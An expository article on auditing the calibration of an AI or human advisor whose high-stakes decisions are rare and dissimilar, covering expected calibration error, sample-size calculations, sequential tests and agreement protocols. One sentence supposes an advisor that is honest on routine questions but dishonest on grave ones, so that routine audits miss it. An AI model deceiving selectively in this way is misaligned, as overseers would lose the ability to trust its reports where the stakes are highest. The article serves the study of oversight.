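# Auditing an AI Advisor's Calibration When High-Stakes Decisions Are Rare and Unlike One Another

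## What a calibration audit checks and why a few decisions strain it

Calibration is agreement between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events then occur. A weather service is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when the service forecast a 70% chance of rain, on about 20% of the days when it forecast 20%, and so on for every probability it states. The idea comes from the study of forecasting, where Philip Dawid's 1982 paper *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* is a standard reference. Machine learning researchers adopted it because many of their systems output probabilities.

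A calibration audit compares a human or AI advisor's past probabilities with what happened, to decide whether to rely on the advisor's next ones. Audits suit routine forecasts, which come in the thousands. They are harder to apply to grave decisions, in which one error could do more harm than errors on a great many routine decisions. Examples are whether to deploy a powerful AI system, sign an arms treaty, or launch a crewed rocket. These decisions are rare and have little in common with one another.

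### Ten forecasts of 70%

Collina, Globus-Harris and Roth (2026), in *Calibration, Decisions, and Collaboration in Learning*, a tutorial for the machine learning conference ICML, explain the check with a hospital model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model gives every patient a probability. To audit it, collect the patients who got the same number. Say ten of them got 70%. If seven of the ten go on to develop sepsis, forecasts and outcomes agree at 70%, and the auditor moves on to the patients who got 20%. Write p for the forecast and y for the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). Perfect calibration is then the requirement that

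$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid p] = p$$

for every value of p the model uses: among the cases with forecast p, the event happens with frequency p.

A calibration audit cannot test the forecast for any one patient, because a 70% forecast of sepsis is compatible with her developing it or not. The auditor also cannot find other patients with exactly her history, which is one form of what philosophers call the reference class problem. The audit avoids this problem by grouping patients according to the forecasts they received.

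Calibration is defined over the long run, but an auditor has only a sample. If a perfectly calibrated model gives each of ten patients a 70% chance of sepsis, exactly seven will have it only about 27% of the time, and six or eight are nearly as likely. Some gap between forecast and frequency is normal, so the auditor needs a measure of how large the gaps are overall.

The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. Group the forecasts by stated probability, take the gap in each group between the stated probability and the observed frequency, and average the gaps, with each group counting in proportion to its size. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, write it in plain counts. If the advisor stated the probability $q_i$ on $n_i$ occasions, and the event happened on $m_i$ of them, then over $T$ forecasts

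$$\text{ECE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_i n_i \left| q_i - \frac{m_i}{n_i} \right|.$$

Suppose an advisor has made 40 forecasts. It gave ten events a 70% chance, and five of them happened. It gave the other thirty a 20% chance, and six happened. The gap between the forecast probability and the observed frequency is 0.2 for the first group and zero for the second, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is (10 × 0.2 + 30 × 0) / 40 = 0.05. Dividing by T, the number of forecasts, makes this an average error per forecast rather than a total.

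A tiny change in forecasts can greatly change ECE. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, imagine two equally common cases, one of which always ends in "yes" and the other always in "no". A forecaster who gives both 50% has an ECE of zero. If the forecaster instead gives the "yes" case 50.1% and the "no" case 49.9%, the forecasts are slightly better, but ECE jumps to 0.499 because each case now forms its own group. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, note that a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts never repeat can show a large error on any finite record, however long. Practitioners respond by grouping nearby forecasts into bins, but the result then depends on the bins. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*,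 complain that researchers rarely justify their choice of bins. The examples below assume an advisor that rounds its forecasts to a short, fixed list of values, which avoids most of these problems.

### What the number is worth to someone who must act

The best reason for a decision maker to care about ECE is a theorem that limits how much payoff they can lose by trusting the forecasts. It applies to someone who treats each forecast as the true probability and picks the action with the highest expected payoff, where payoffs run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). If the advisor's ECE is at most e, this person's average payoff is at most 2e below what any other rule based only on the forecasts could achieve.

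For the proof, suppose the advisor states p, and the event happens with frequency q among the cases with that forecast. An action's expected payoff is a weighted average of its payoff if the event happens and its payoff if it does not. Both payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so shifting the weight from p to q moves the average by at most |p − q|. The action that looked best at p can therefore be worse than it looked by at most |p − q|, and another action can be better than it looked by at most the same amount. The other action's real advantage is then at most 2|p − q|. Averaged over all the forecasts, |p − q| becomes the ECE, so the average advantage is at most twice the ECE.

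The factor of 2 can't be reduced, because Gopalan and Hu give a case that attains it. Suppose an event happens 55% of the time, the advisor always states 50%, and the decision maker scores 1 for each correct prediction. At 50%, "yes" and "no" look equally good, so the decision maker might always choose "no". That averages 0.45, while always choosing "yes" would have averaged 0.55. The loss is 0.10, twice the ECE of 0.05.

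Usually the loss is smaller, by an amount that depends on the probability at which the person's choice changes. In an example from Hu and Wu, an advisor states a 40% chance of rain on days when it rains 20% of the time, and 60% on days when it rains 80% of the time. The ECE is 0.2. Someone who carries an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50% loses nothing, since each forecast is on the same side of 50% as the true frequency. But a person who hates getting wet and takes the umbrella at anything above 30% carries it on all the 40% days, when the true chance of rain is 20% and she would do better to leave it at home. If a needless umbrella is a loss of 0.3 and a soaking is a loss of 0.7, the mistake adds 0.10 to her expected loss on each of those days. ECE gives an upper bound that holds for every such person, and it can be well above what a particular person loses.

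The theorem's payoff scale is a convention, so the possible loss grows with the stakes. If the best and worst results differ by $10 million, an ECE of 0.02 allows an average loss of up to $400,000 per decision. The guarantee also holds only on average, over the same mix of cases that produced the ECE.

The remaining condition, that the competing rules see only the forecast, is the easiest to forget. In a post on a statistics blog hosted at Columbia University, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman calls the result close to tautological once this condition is explicit. Organisations often keep a human expert involved in decisions because she may have information the model lacks, and the theorem does not cover how she should combine that information with the forecast. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) likewise states that a calibrated probability directly ensures trustworthiness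 only when the decision maker has no information beyond the model's.

### Calibration is not accuracy

A forecaster can be calibrated without distinguishing one case from another. If 40% of a hospital's patients develop sepsis, a model that states 40% for every patient is perfectly calibrated. So is a model that states 100% for each patient who will develop sepsis and 0% for everyone else. Both have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but only the second helps doctors decide which patients to treat.

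Other scores, such as the Brier score, do separate the constant forecast from the perfect one. The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. Here it is 0.24 for the constant forecast and 0 for the perfect one. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model can push its ECE toward zero by stating its overall success rate every time, but this does not minimise the Brier score.

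The 2e guarantee still holds, but it is weak because it compares following the advisor only with other rules that use nothing but the forecasts. When every forecast is 40%, any such rule has to treat every patient alike, and following the advisor is as good as any other way of doing that. Two calibrated advisors can also disagree about the same case. As Gopalan and Hu note, one may give tomorrow a 60% chance of rain and the other 30%, because the two sort days into different groups.

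An average over all cases can also hide errors within groups. Collina and colleagues describe a population in which 80% of women and 20% of men develop sepsis, for an overall rate of 50%. A forecast of 50% for every patient is calibrated overall but off by 30 percentage points within each sex.

### Rarity and heterogeneity

At a briefing in March 2026, reporters repeatedly asked NASA officials for the odds on Artemis II, a mission to send four astronauts around the Moon. *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?* (Wall, 2026) reports the answer from John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team. He said that new rockets have historically succeeded on about half of their first flights, while programmes that launch regularly could expect a failure rate of about 1 in 50 by their second or third flight. Artemis II fitted neither case, because it was its rocket's second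 flight but came some three and a half years after the first. Honeycutt placed the risk somewhere between the two and declined to be more exact, "given the small amount of data". He did think NASA was in a much better position than one in two, according to Scientific American's *NASA says teams are ‘go’ for fresh Artemis II moon launch attempt*.

That answer reflects two separate difficulties. The first is that there are few outcomes, since the rocket had flown only once. The space shuttle suggests that even a dozen flights would have settled less than one might hope. Its managers believed the risk of losing a crew was 1 in 100, but Wall quotes a report by NASA's inspector general that the true figure for the early flights was later found to be 1 in 10. At a constant risk of 1 in 10 per flight, twelve flights in a row would pass without a loss about 28% of the time, compared with about 89%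 at 1 in 100, so a clean run of twelve would fit either figure. Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, proves a related result for AI models: the rarer a model's errors, the more cases an auditor needs to check its calibration to a precision that matches the error rate.

The other difficulty is that the available outcomes may come from cases too different to compare. Honeycutt's figures of 1 in 2 and 1 in 50 differ because they come from different sets of past launches, and counting more launches of either sort would not show which set Artemis II belongs to. An audit needs resolved cases similar enough that the advisor's error on one is evidence about its error on another.

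High-stakes decisions are usually both rare and unlike one another, but either difficulty can occur alone. Twelve launches of the same rocket under the same conditions would be rare but alike, so waiting for more launches would solve the problem. A very long record drawn from many unrelated fields has the opposite problem, because its pooled ECE may be precise and still not describe any of the fields. For example, *Just Ask Jev*, a 2026 paper on a model that detects misbehaviour in AI systems, reports an ECE of 0.047 across all its benchmarks together but a median of 0.168 within single benchmarks, where chance alone would have given a perfectly calibrated model about 0.074.

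### An advisor with 10,000 routine forecasts and twelve grave decisions

Some AI systems already have long and good forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares them with the best human forecasters on a standing benchmark. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, a team of ten professionals outscored a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in summer 2026. Wilson (2026) found in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that this difference was not statistically significant.

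Nobody yet knows how far this success carries over to other kinds of questions. Scott Alexander makes that the central problem in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. His worrying example is AI progress, which human and AI forecasters who do well on other topics have underestimated year after year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Some experts see nothing wrong with the forecasters' methods and suggest treating the misses as one large correlated failure. If they are right, these misses provide far less evidence than the same number of independent misses would.

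Suppose an AI advisor has made 10,000 routine forecasts, on matters such as delivery dates, sales figures and software faults, and all have been resolved. Their ECE is 0.02, so anyone who follows the advisor on such questions gives up at most 0.04 per decision on average. The advisor has also forecast the probability that going ahead would end in serious failure for each of twelve grave decisions: five deployments of powerful AI systems, four treaties and three crewed launches. Suppose, generously, that all twelve outcomes are known. For a thirteenth grave decision, the advisor puts the chance of serious failure at 3%. How far do the 10,012 outcomes justify acting on that 3%?

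Some theorists would rely on the advisor's long record, which is also the basis for protocols in which a person and an AI exchange forecasts until they agree. Critics answer that a guarantee about the average case doesn't protect a dozen exceptional ones. One could weight each error by what is at stake, so that the grave decisions dominate the audit. Others would require calibration within each kind of decision, with treaties and launches checked separately. But one can also argue for pooling all the one-off decisions into a single record, because the audit tests the advisor's judgement rather than the particular rocket or treaty. An advisor might also be honest on routine questions and dishonest on grave ones, in which case no number of routine outcomes would help. Some would stop relying on outcomes for the gravest decisions and look for other evidence instead.

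## How many comparable outcomes an audit needs

Part of the dispute over the advisor's 3% is about which past outcomes resemble the thirteenth decision. If they all did, the advisor's error on any one case would be equally good evidence about its error on the next, and standard statistics would give the length of record an audit needs. Everyone in the dispute has to accept that result. The counts below assume this degree of resemblance. Real grave decisions resemble one another less, so the counts are best read as minimums.

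### How far chance moves an observed frequency

Take n cases that all received the same probability p, and suppose p is correct. Each outcome is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. It therefore differs from p by 1 − p with probability p, and by p with probability 1 − p. The average squared difference, or variance, is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

If the outcomes are independent, their variances add up, so the number of events among the n cases has variance np(1 − p). Dividing by n turns the count into a frequency, whose typical distance from p is

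$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The standard error measures how far an observed success rate typically differs from the true rate by chance. For a 70% forecast, it is about 14 percentage points with ten cases and 1.4 points with a thousand, so a record a hundred times longer is only ten times more precise. These figures assume that the outcomes are independent, and outcomes that tend to go wrong together provide less information.

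### Catching a stated risk that is too low

An auditor can treat the stated probability as a hypothesis and reject it only if failures occur more often than chance would easily explain. The chance of rejecting a probability that was right is the significance level, usually set at 5%. The audit's power is the chance of rejecting a probability that was wrong, and 80% is a common target.

Let the stated risk be p₀ and the true risk p₁, which is higher. If p₀ is right, the observed frequency exceeds it by more than 1.645 standard errors only 5% of the time, so that is where she sets the bar for rejection. If p₁ is right, the frequency clears the bar 80% of the time provided the bar lies 0.84 standard errors below p₁. Both conditions hold when

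$$p_0 + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n}} = p_1 - 0.84\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}},$$

and solving for n gives

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2.$$

The table applies this to an advisor that states half the true risk.

| Stated risk | True risk | Outcomes needed | Failures expected if the stated risk is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | about 70 | 7 |
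| 5% | 10% | about 150 | 7.5 |
| 3% | 6% | about 260 | 7.8 |
| 1% | 2% | about 800 | 8 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 8,000 | 8 |

The formula treats the frequency as a smooth bell curve. Exact calculations with whole numbers of failures give counts 5 to 15% higher.

The last column shows why the number of cases needed grows roughly as one over the probability. When p is small, 1 − p is nearly 1, and putting p₁ = 2p₀ into the formula reduces it to about 8/p₀. The auditor therefore needs enough cases to expect about eight failures at a risk of p₀, which means 160 cases at a risk of 5% and 8,000 at 0.1%. With eight failures expected, chance typically moves the count by about three, so she can usually tell eight from sixteen.

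The number of outcomes an audit needs depends even more on the size of the advisor's error than on the size of the risk. If an advisor says 70% and the true rate is 60%, the auditor needs about 136 outcomes to detect the error. If the true rate is 65%, she needs about 534, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number needed.

Large errors take far fewer outcomes to detect. If an advisor puts a risk at 1% when it is really 10%, 29 outcomes are enough to detect the error with 80% power, by an exact calculation. The test rejects the stated figure if at least two of those outcomes are failures. This makes it awkward to audit grave decisions by their outcomes, because disasters must happen before the audit can show that a stated risk is too low.

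### Twelve outcomes

Suppose the advisor had recommended going ahead in all twelve grave decisions, each time with 90% confidence of success. If that confidence is right, three or more failures would happen 11% of the time, which is too often to count against the advisor at the 5% level. Four or more would happen 2.6% of the time, so an auditor would need at least four failures to reject the 90% figure.

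If the true success rate is 70%, the advisor understates the risk of failure by a factor of three, but the four or more failures needed to detect this occur only 51% of the time. The test's power rises to 93% if the true rate is 50% and falls to 21% if it is 80%. Twelve outcomes can therefore expose extreme overconfidence, but they will usually miss milder overconfidence that is still unsafe. To detect a true rate of 70% with 80% power, the auditor would need 25 decisions.

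Errors are harder to detect when the stated risks are lower. If the advisor had put the chance of serious failure at 3% every time, as it does for the thirteenth decision, two failures would be enough to reject the figure. But if the true risk were 6%, two or more failures would occur only 16% of the time, and even a true risk of 10% would go undetected two times in three.

Suppose instead that all twelve decisions turned out well. To see which failure rates this leaves open, let f be the true rate. A run of n successes has probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The auditor can rule out, at 95% confidence, any f that would make such a run less likely than 5%, so the highest rate still standing solves

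$$(1-f)^n = 0.05.$$

A perfect record on twelve grave decisions is compatible with a failure rate as high as 22%, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound.

Taking logarithms gives a shortcut. The logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small f the logarithm of 1 − f is close to −f, so nf ≈ 3 and

$$f \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Under the statistical rule of three, after n cases without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. For twelve cases this gives 25%, which is a little high because the approximation is accurate only when the bound is small. To bring the bound down to 3%, the auditor needs about a hundred successes in a row, and for 0.1% about three thousand.

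### Auditing every probability at once

Each test so far has concerned a single stated probability, but an auditor may want to know whether an advisor is calibrated at all the probabilities it uses. The 10,000 routine forecasts have an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02, and what that means depends on how many different probabilities the advisor used. ECE adds up the sizes of the gaps between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so gaps due to chance never cancel. If the advisor used ten evenly spaced probabilities a thousand times each, perfect calibration would still produce an ECE of about 0.010, and the reported 0.02, being well above that, would point to a real but modest error. If it used a hundred probabilities a hundred times each, chance alone would produce about 0.031, and 0.02 would be unusually good.

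When forecasts rarely repeat, auditors have to group nearby values into bins, which introduces a bias in the other direction. Suppose an advisor says 61% for events that happen 66% of the time, and equally often says 69% for events that happen 64% of the time. If both go in one bin, the average forecast and the average frequency are both 65%, which hides the five-point error in each. Narrower bins would separate the two forecasts but contain too few cases to measure the errors.

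*Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (Sun, Song and Hero, 2023) works out the best compromise between noise and blurring for a closely related task, using past outcomes to correct a model's probabilities. With B bins and n outcomes, the paper's bound on the squared error has a noise term that grows like B/n and a blurring term that shrinks like 1/B². The two balance when B grows as the cube root of n. If all the constants were 1, that would mean about 22 bins for 10,000 outcomes.

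No choice of bins is safe without some assumption about the errors. *T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2023) proves that if the true frequency can be any continuous function of the forecast, no test can reliably detect miscalibration, however many outcomes it uses. Suppose a test wrongly rejects calibrated forecasters at most 5% of the time. In the worst case, it will miss an average error of 0.1 or more at least 95% of the time, which is no better than rejecting 5% of forecasters at random.

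The proof uses curves that oscillate. For example, a forecaster might be too high at 60.01%, too low at 60.02%, too high again at 60.03%, and so on. If its forecasts never repeat, the auditor sees one outcome at each value, and the errors cancel over any range wide enough to contain several outcomes. More data would let her use narrower bins, but for any amount of data, some curve oscillates too fast for her to detect.

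To draw a useful conclusion, the auditor has to assume that the error changes smoothly with the forecast. Lee and colleagues show how large an error must then be for a test to detect it. If any change in the forecast changes the error by at most a fixed multiple of that amount, the smallest detectable error shrinks as n to the power −2/5, where n is the number of outcomes. Halving it takes between five and six times as many outcomes. Their own test corrects the measured error for chance and compares it with what a calibrated model would produce. It repeats this at several bin widths and rejects calibration if the error is too large at any of them.

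Their results on image classifiers show why an auditor cannot rank models by ECE alone. One model with an ECE of 0.62% failed the test and another with 1.13% passed, although both had received the same kind of correction and were tested on 8,000 images from the same collection. An advisor that rounds its probabilities to a fixed list of values avoids the impossibility result, because outcomes can then be counted separately for each value. The auditor can check each count with the simple tests above, but she must allow for the number of checks she makes.

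### A cheaper question about the whole curve

Another option is to measure miscalibration by the distance from calibration, as *Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time* (Hu, Jambulapati and colleagues, 2024) does. This is roughly the smallest average change to the forecasts that would make them perfectly calibrated. The earlier forecaster who says 50.1% for events that always happen and 49.9% for events that never do has an ECE of 0.499. But moving each forecast by 0.1 points to 50% would make it calibrated, so its distance from calibration is at most 0.001.

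The test must pass perfectly calibrated forecasters, fail those at a distance of e or more from perfect calibration, and give the right answer at least two-thirds of the time. On the order of 1/e² outcomes are enough for this, and no method can work with fewer than that order. For two other measures, which smooth or bin the forecasts before measuring the gaps between forecasts and outcomes, any test provably needs on the order of 1/e^2.5 outcomes, apart from a logarithmic factor for one of them. With the unknown constants set to 1, an e of 0.02 means 2,500 outcomes for the distance measure and about 17,700 for the other two.

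The hard cases in their proof are forecasters whose errors are positive at some forecast values and negative at neighbouring ones. These errors count in full under the smoothed and binned measures they study, so a test has to detect them. But they mostly add little to the distance from calibration, because small changes that merge neighbouring forecasts remove them.

Hu and colleagues also simulated events that were each one percentage point more likely than stated. With 1,025 outcomes, a test based on a measure closely related to the distance typically gave an upper bound of 0.01 on the error, which was its true value. A test based on the smoothed ECE gave a looser bound of 0.05, which tightened only to 0.03 with 2,049 outcomes.

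The saving means giving up a guarantee for someone who must act on the forecasts. Following the advisor loses her at most 2e when e is the ECE, but she can lose more than that when e is the distance. For example, suppose she sees the earlier forecasts of 50.1% and 49.9%, and must choose between a certain payoff of 0.6 and a gamble that pays 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If she follows the forecasts, she never gambles, because neither exceeds 60%, and she averages 0.6. She would have averaged 0.8 by gambling whenever the forecast was 50.1%. She therefore loses 0.2 per decision, although the distance is at most 0.001.

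### Measuring the error takes more than detecting it

All of these tests give a yes or no answer. An auditor who wants to use the 2e guarantee needs to know how large the ECE is, and that is a harder problem. Wang works out its cost for AI models that answer questions and state a confidence in each answer. Let r be the share of answers the model gets wrong and n the number of answers the auditor has checked. The smoothness assumption is that when the stated confidence changes by some amount, the calibration gap changes by at most L times that amount. In the worst case, the error in estimating ECE is then of the order

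$$\left(\frac{L r}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

The formula comes from the same trade-off between blurring and noise. With B bins, the gap can vary by up to L/B within a bin, so blurring can hide at most about that much. Each bin holds about n/B answers, and for a model that is usually right the variance of an answer is about r, so the noise in a bin is about √(rB/n). Setting the two equal gives B = (L²n/r)^(1/3), and both are then about (Lr/n)^(1/3), as in the formula. Wang also proves that when the auditor takes cases as they come, no method can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor, if at all. The proof assumes that many of the model's confidence scores lie near its actual success rate.

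The error in the estimate shrinks with the cube root of the number of outcomes, so halving it takes eight times as many. For a model that errs 5% of the time, with L = 1, estimating ECE to within 0.01 takes about 50,000 outcomes. Wang compares this with 61 outcomes for detecting a calibration error of 0.01. This comparison overstates the advantage of testing, because 61 comes from a lower bound, below which no test can reliably detect the error. The test described earlier, with 5% significance and 80% power, needs about 3,100 outcomes to tell an error rate of 5% from one of 6%, which is still only about a sixteenth of the number needed for estimation.

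Wang also finds a threshold for detection. When the miscalibration is as large as the error rate, as when a model's stated error rate is 1% and its true rate is 2%, detection becomes possible only once n × r is around 1. Below that, the record will probably contain at most one error. This is the one-over-the-probability rule without the constant. In practice an auditor wants n × r to be about 8, as in the table. At r = 1% that means about 800 outcomes, whereas estimating the ECE to within 0.01 takes about 10,000. At r = 0.1%, detection takes about 8,000 outcomes and estimation to within 0.001 takes about a million.

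With L = 1, Wang's formula gives the following floors for the benchmarks that researchers use to compare AI models. A difference in ECE below a benchmark's floor could be noise.

| Benchmark | Questions | Assumed error rate | Floor for ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 14,042 | 15% | 0.022 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 1,319 | 8% | 0.039 |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 817 | 40% | 0.079 |
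| One typical MMLU subject | 250 | 15% | 0.084 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 198 | 50% | 0.136 |

By Wang's count, typical claimed improvements fall below the floor on 7 of 11 benchmarks. That count depends on what one considers a typical improvement, so the floors themselves are more useful. An auditor can still detect plenty of miscalibration above them. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024, had an ECE of 0.118 on MMLU, where Wang puts its floor at about 0.025 after estimating L from the data. On the much smaller TruthfulQA, its ECE was 0.192 and its floor was 0.093.

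Wang's claim that 65% of the rankings within MMLU subjects are noise is weaker, because he compares gaps in accuracy with the floor for calibration, and accuracy is far easier to measure.

An audit needs fewer outcomes when the auditor makes stronger assumptions. Wang shows that if the auditor assumes a model's miscalibration has a simple shape, such as uniform overconfidence that one number can describe, the error shrinks as one over the square root of n. The auditor then risks missing any miscalibration that has a different shape. Wang also finds that choosing which cases to check can restore the square-root rate.

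### What medical researchers ask for

Medicine has long tested risk models on new patients, and its guidance gives a rough sense of what these rates mean in practice. A common rule of thumb is to include at least 100 patients who had the event and 100 who did not, or 200 of each for a full calibration curve. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, tested six published models on samples of different sizes from a large dataset and recommended at least 100 events, ideally 200 or more.

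More recent guidance recommends calculating the sample size for the specific model being audited. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) show how a small sample can make a perfectly calibrated model look badly wrong. They simulated 100 audits of a model that predicts whether hospital patients with covid-19 will deteriorate. Each audit had 100 patients, with outcomes drawn so that the model was perfectly calibrated. Among patients with a stated risk of 90%, the estimated frequency of deterioration ranged from about 60% to 100% across the audits. Among those with a stated risk below 5%, it ranged from zero to about 30%.

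For that model, Riley and colleagues recommend a sample of 949 patients, of whom 408 would be expected to deteriorate. Estimates from different samples of that size would spread over 5 to 15 percentage points in most parts of the curve. With 233 patients, of whom only 100 would be expected to deteriorate, the spread is 20 to 25 points. With 2,137 patients it is still 5 to 10 points, and they think so large a sample is hard to justify given the cost.

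These numbers are for a common event, since 43% of the patients deteriorated. If serious failures happened 3% of the time, collecting 100 of them would take more than 3,300 decisions. Riley and colleagues add that an audit should at least be precise around the probabilities at which a decision would change. For a grave decision those probabilities are usually low, and failures are scarcest among cases with low predicted probabilities.

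### Checking the record as it grows

The calculations above assume that the auditor fixes the number of outcomes in advance and tests once. People who rely on an advisor are more likely to test again after each new result, especially a bad one, and each test is another chance for a false alarm. If an auditor runs a two-sided test at the 5% level at ten evenly spaced points in a long record, a perfectly calibrated advisor fails at least once about 19% of the time. If the auditor never stops testing, the advisor will eventually fail. Even over twelve decisions with a correct stated success rate of 90%, testing after every decision instead of once at the end raises the chance of a false alarm from 2.6% to 6.2%.

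Sequential tests avoid this problem by treating the audit as a series of bets against the advisor. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) developed the method for forecasts that arrive over time, and Henzi, Puke and colleagues (2022), in *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test*, give a simple version for yes-or-no events. The auditor starts with a score of 1. Before each outcome she picks a probability q that she thinks may be better than the advisor's p. If the event happens she multiplies her score by q/p, and if it does not she multiplies it by (1 − q)/(1 − p). When the advisor is right, the expected multiplier is

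$$p\cdot\frac{q}{p} + (1-p)\cdot\frac{1-q}{1-p} = 1,$$

so she cannot expect to gain, whatever q she picks. Statisticians call her running score an e-value.

If the advisor is calibrated, Ville's inequality implies that the chance of the score ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the auditor checks it. She can therefore stop and reject the claim of calibration as soon as the score reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

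If the auditor bets on 70% for the twelve decisions with a stated success rate of 90%, each success multiplies her score by 7/9 and each failure multiplies it by 3. Three failures at the start bring the score to 27, so she can reject the advisor's figure at once. If eight successes come first and then four failures, the score is only about 11, and she cannot reject the figure, although the single test at the end would have. If the true rate is 70%, she catches the error within twelve decisions about 35% of the time, compared with 51% for the single test. Her chance is lower because this test lets her check the score whenever she likes. She can also continue it when a thirteenth outcome comes in, which the single test does not allow.

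In their simulations, Henzi and colleagues likewise found less power than in the classical Hosmer-Lemeshow test, which compares expected and observed counts across bins. But the classical test's result can depend heavily on the choice of bins. When they applied it to one set of predictions of credit card defaults in Taiwan, reasonable choices gave p-values from 0 to 0.91, so an analyst could have chosen bins to get the desired verdict.

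Watching a record over time can also reveal errors that a single test would miss. In *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026) point out that forecasts that are too low in one period and too high in the next can look calibrated when pooled. They applied sequential tests to monthly inflation forecasts for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland, and found that calibration failed mostly in distinct episodes. One family of models was badly overconfident in the United States around the global financial crisis and in the euro area during the post-pandemic inflation surge.

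Slow outcomes make the method less sensitive. When an auditor has to make new bets before the old ones resolve, she can't multiply all the results together. Grob and colleagues describe one remedy for monthly forecasts that look twelve months ahead. The auditor keeps twelve separate scores, updates each once a year, and averages the highest value that each has reached. To hold false alarms to 5%, that average must reach about 135 instead of 20. An arms treaty can take far longer than a year to succeed or fail, so an auditor may have to judge the advisor's forecast for the next treaty before the last one is resolved.

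## The case for trusting a long calibrated record

An advisor with 10,000 resolved forecasts has a long enough record for most of these tests. If it passes, someone who knows nothing beyond its forecasts loses little by following them. But a committee deciding on a treaty or a launch usually knows something the advisor doesn't. The best argument for basing human-AI collaboration on calibration is that two calibrated parties can combine what they know without either having to understand how the other thinks.

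### Exchanging forecasts until they agree

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, start with a doctor and a model that have different information. The model has learned from far more patients than the doctor will ever meet, but she can notice how a patient reacts to touch, which is hard to turn into data. In their tutorial, Collina and colleagues point out that no fixed rule for combining the two forecasts, such as taking the average, leaves the pair better off in every situation.

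In an agreement protocol, the two parties instead discuss one new case each day. The model states a probability, the doctor replies with her own, the model revises, and so on until two successive forecasts are within a margin ε of each other. Then both learn the outcome. In the tutorial's example, the successive forecasts of one patient's sepsis risk are 10%, 95%, 35%, 68% and 65%. The parties exchange only these numbers, but each may use its own observations, the conversation so far and everything that happened on earlier days.

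The protocol works if both parties meet a condition called conversation calibration. Each party's forecasts must be calibrated separately for each number the other might just have stated. Among the days when the model said 10% and the doctor replied 40%, the event must happen 40% of the time, and likewise for every other pair of numbers in every round. If p is the speaker's forecast in round k and p′ is the other party's forecast in round k − 1, the condition is

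$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid p, p'] = p,$$

averaged over the days when the conversation got as far as round k. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026), which studies agents that exchange either actions or probabilities, treats this as a case of cross-calibration, in which a forecast stays correct on average even given somebody else's forecast.

This condition is manageable because it depends only on the latest message. If both parties round their forecasts to the nearest 10%, there are 121 possible pairs of successive forecasts but 161,051 possible five-message conversations. A perfect reasoner would be calibrated given the whole conversation, but no realistic record could confirm that.

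### Why disagreement cannot last

Consider again the days when the model said 10% and the doctor replied 40%. If she is conversation-calibrated, the event happened on 40% of them. Her average squared error on those days is then 0.24, and the model's is 0.33. The difference, 0.09, is the square of their 30-point disagreement. In general, if an event happens with frequency v, the average squared error of a forecast v′ is

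$$v(1-v')^2 + (1-v)v'^2 = v(1-v) + (v'-v)^2.$$

The squared error for a forecast of v has only the first term, so a calibrated reply lowers the squared error by (v′ − v)². The same holds when the model replies in turn.

A conversation continues only if the last two forecasts differed by at least ε, in which case the reply lowered the squared error by at least ε². Suppose that after some round the parties still disagree on more than a fraction δ of all days. That round must have lowered the average squared error over all days by more than ε²δ, since a calibrated reply did not raise the squared error on the days when they agreed. The average squared error starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 0, so there can be at most 1/(ε²δ) such rounds.

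This is the theorem of Collina and colleagues. If both parties are conversation-calibrated and the number of days T is large enough, then on a 1 − δ fraction of days they agree within ε after at most

$$K = \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2\delta}$$

rounds. Over the whole record, the forecasts they end with also have a lower average squared error than the model's opening forecasts or the doctor's first replies. For a finite record the exact bound is 1/(ε²δ − β(T)), where β(T) is an allowance for rounding and for imperfect calibration that shrinks to zero as T grows. Once β(T) is at most half of ε²δ, the parties need at most 2/(ε²δ) rounds.

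For agreement within 10 percentage points on 90% of days, 1/(ε²δ) is 1,000 rounds, which is more than any doctor would complete. But this figure is very pessimistic because it allows for an initial squared error of 1, which means being certain and wrong every time. Always saying 50% gives a squared error of only 0.25, and starting from there, the same argument gives 250 rounds.

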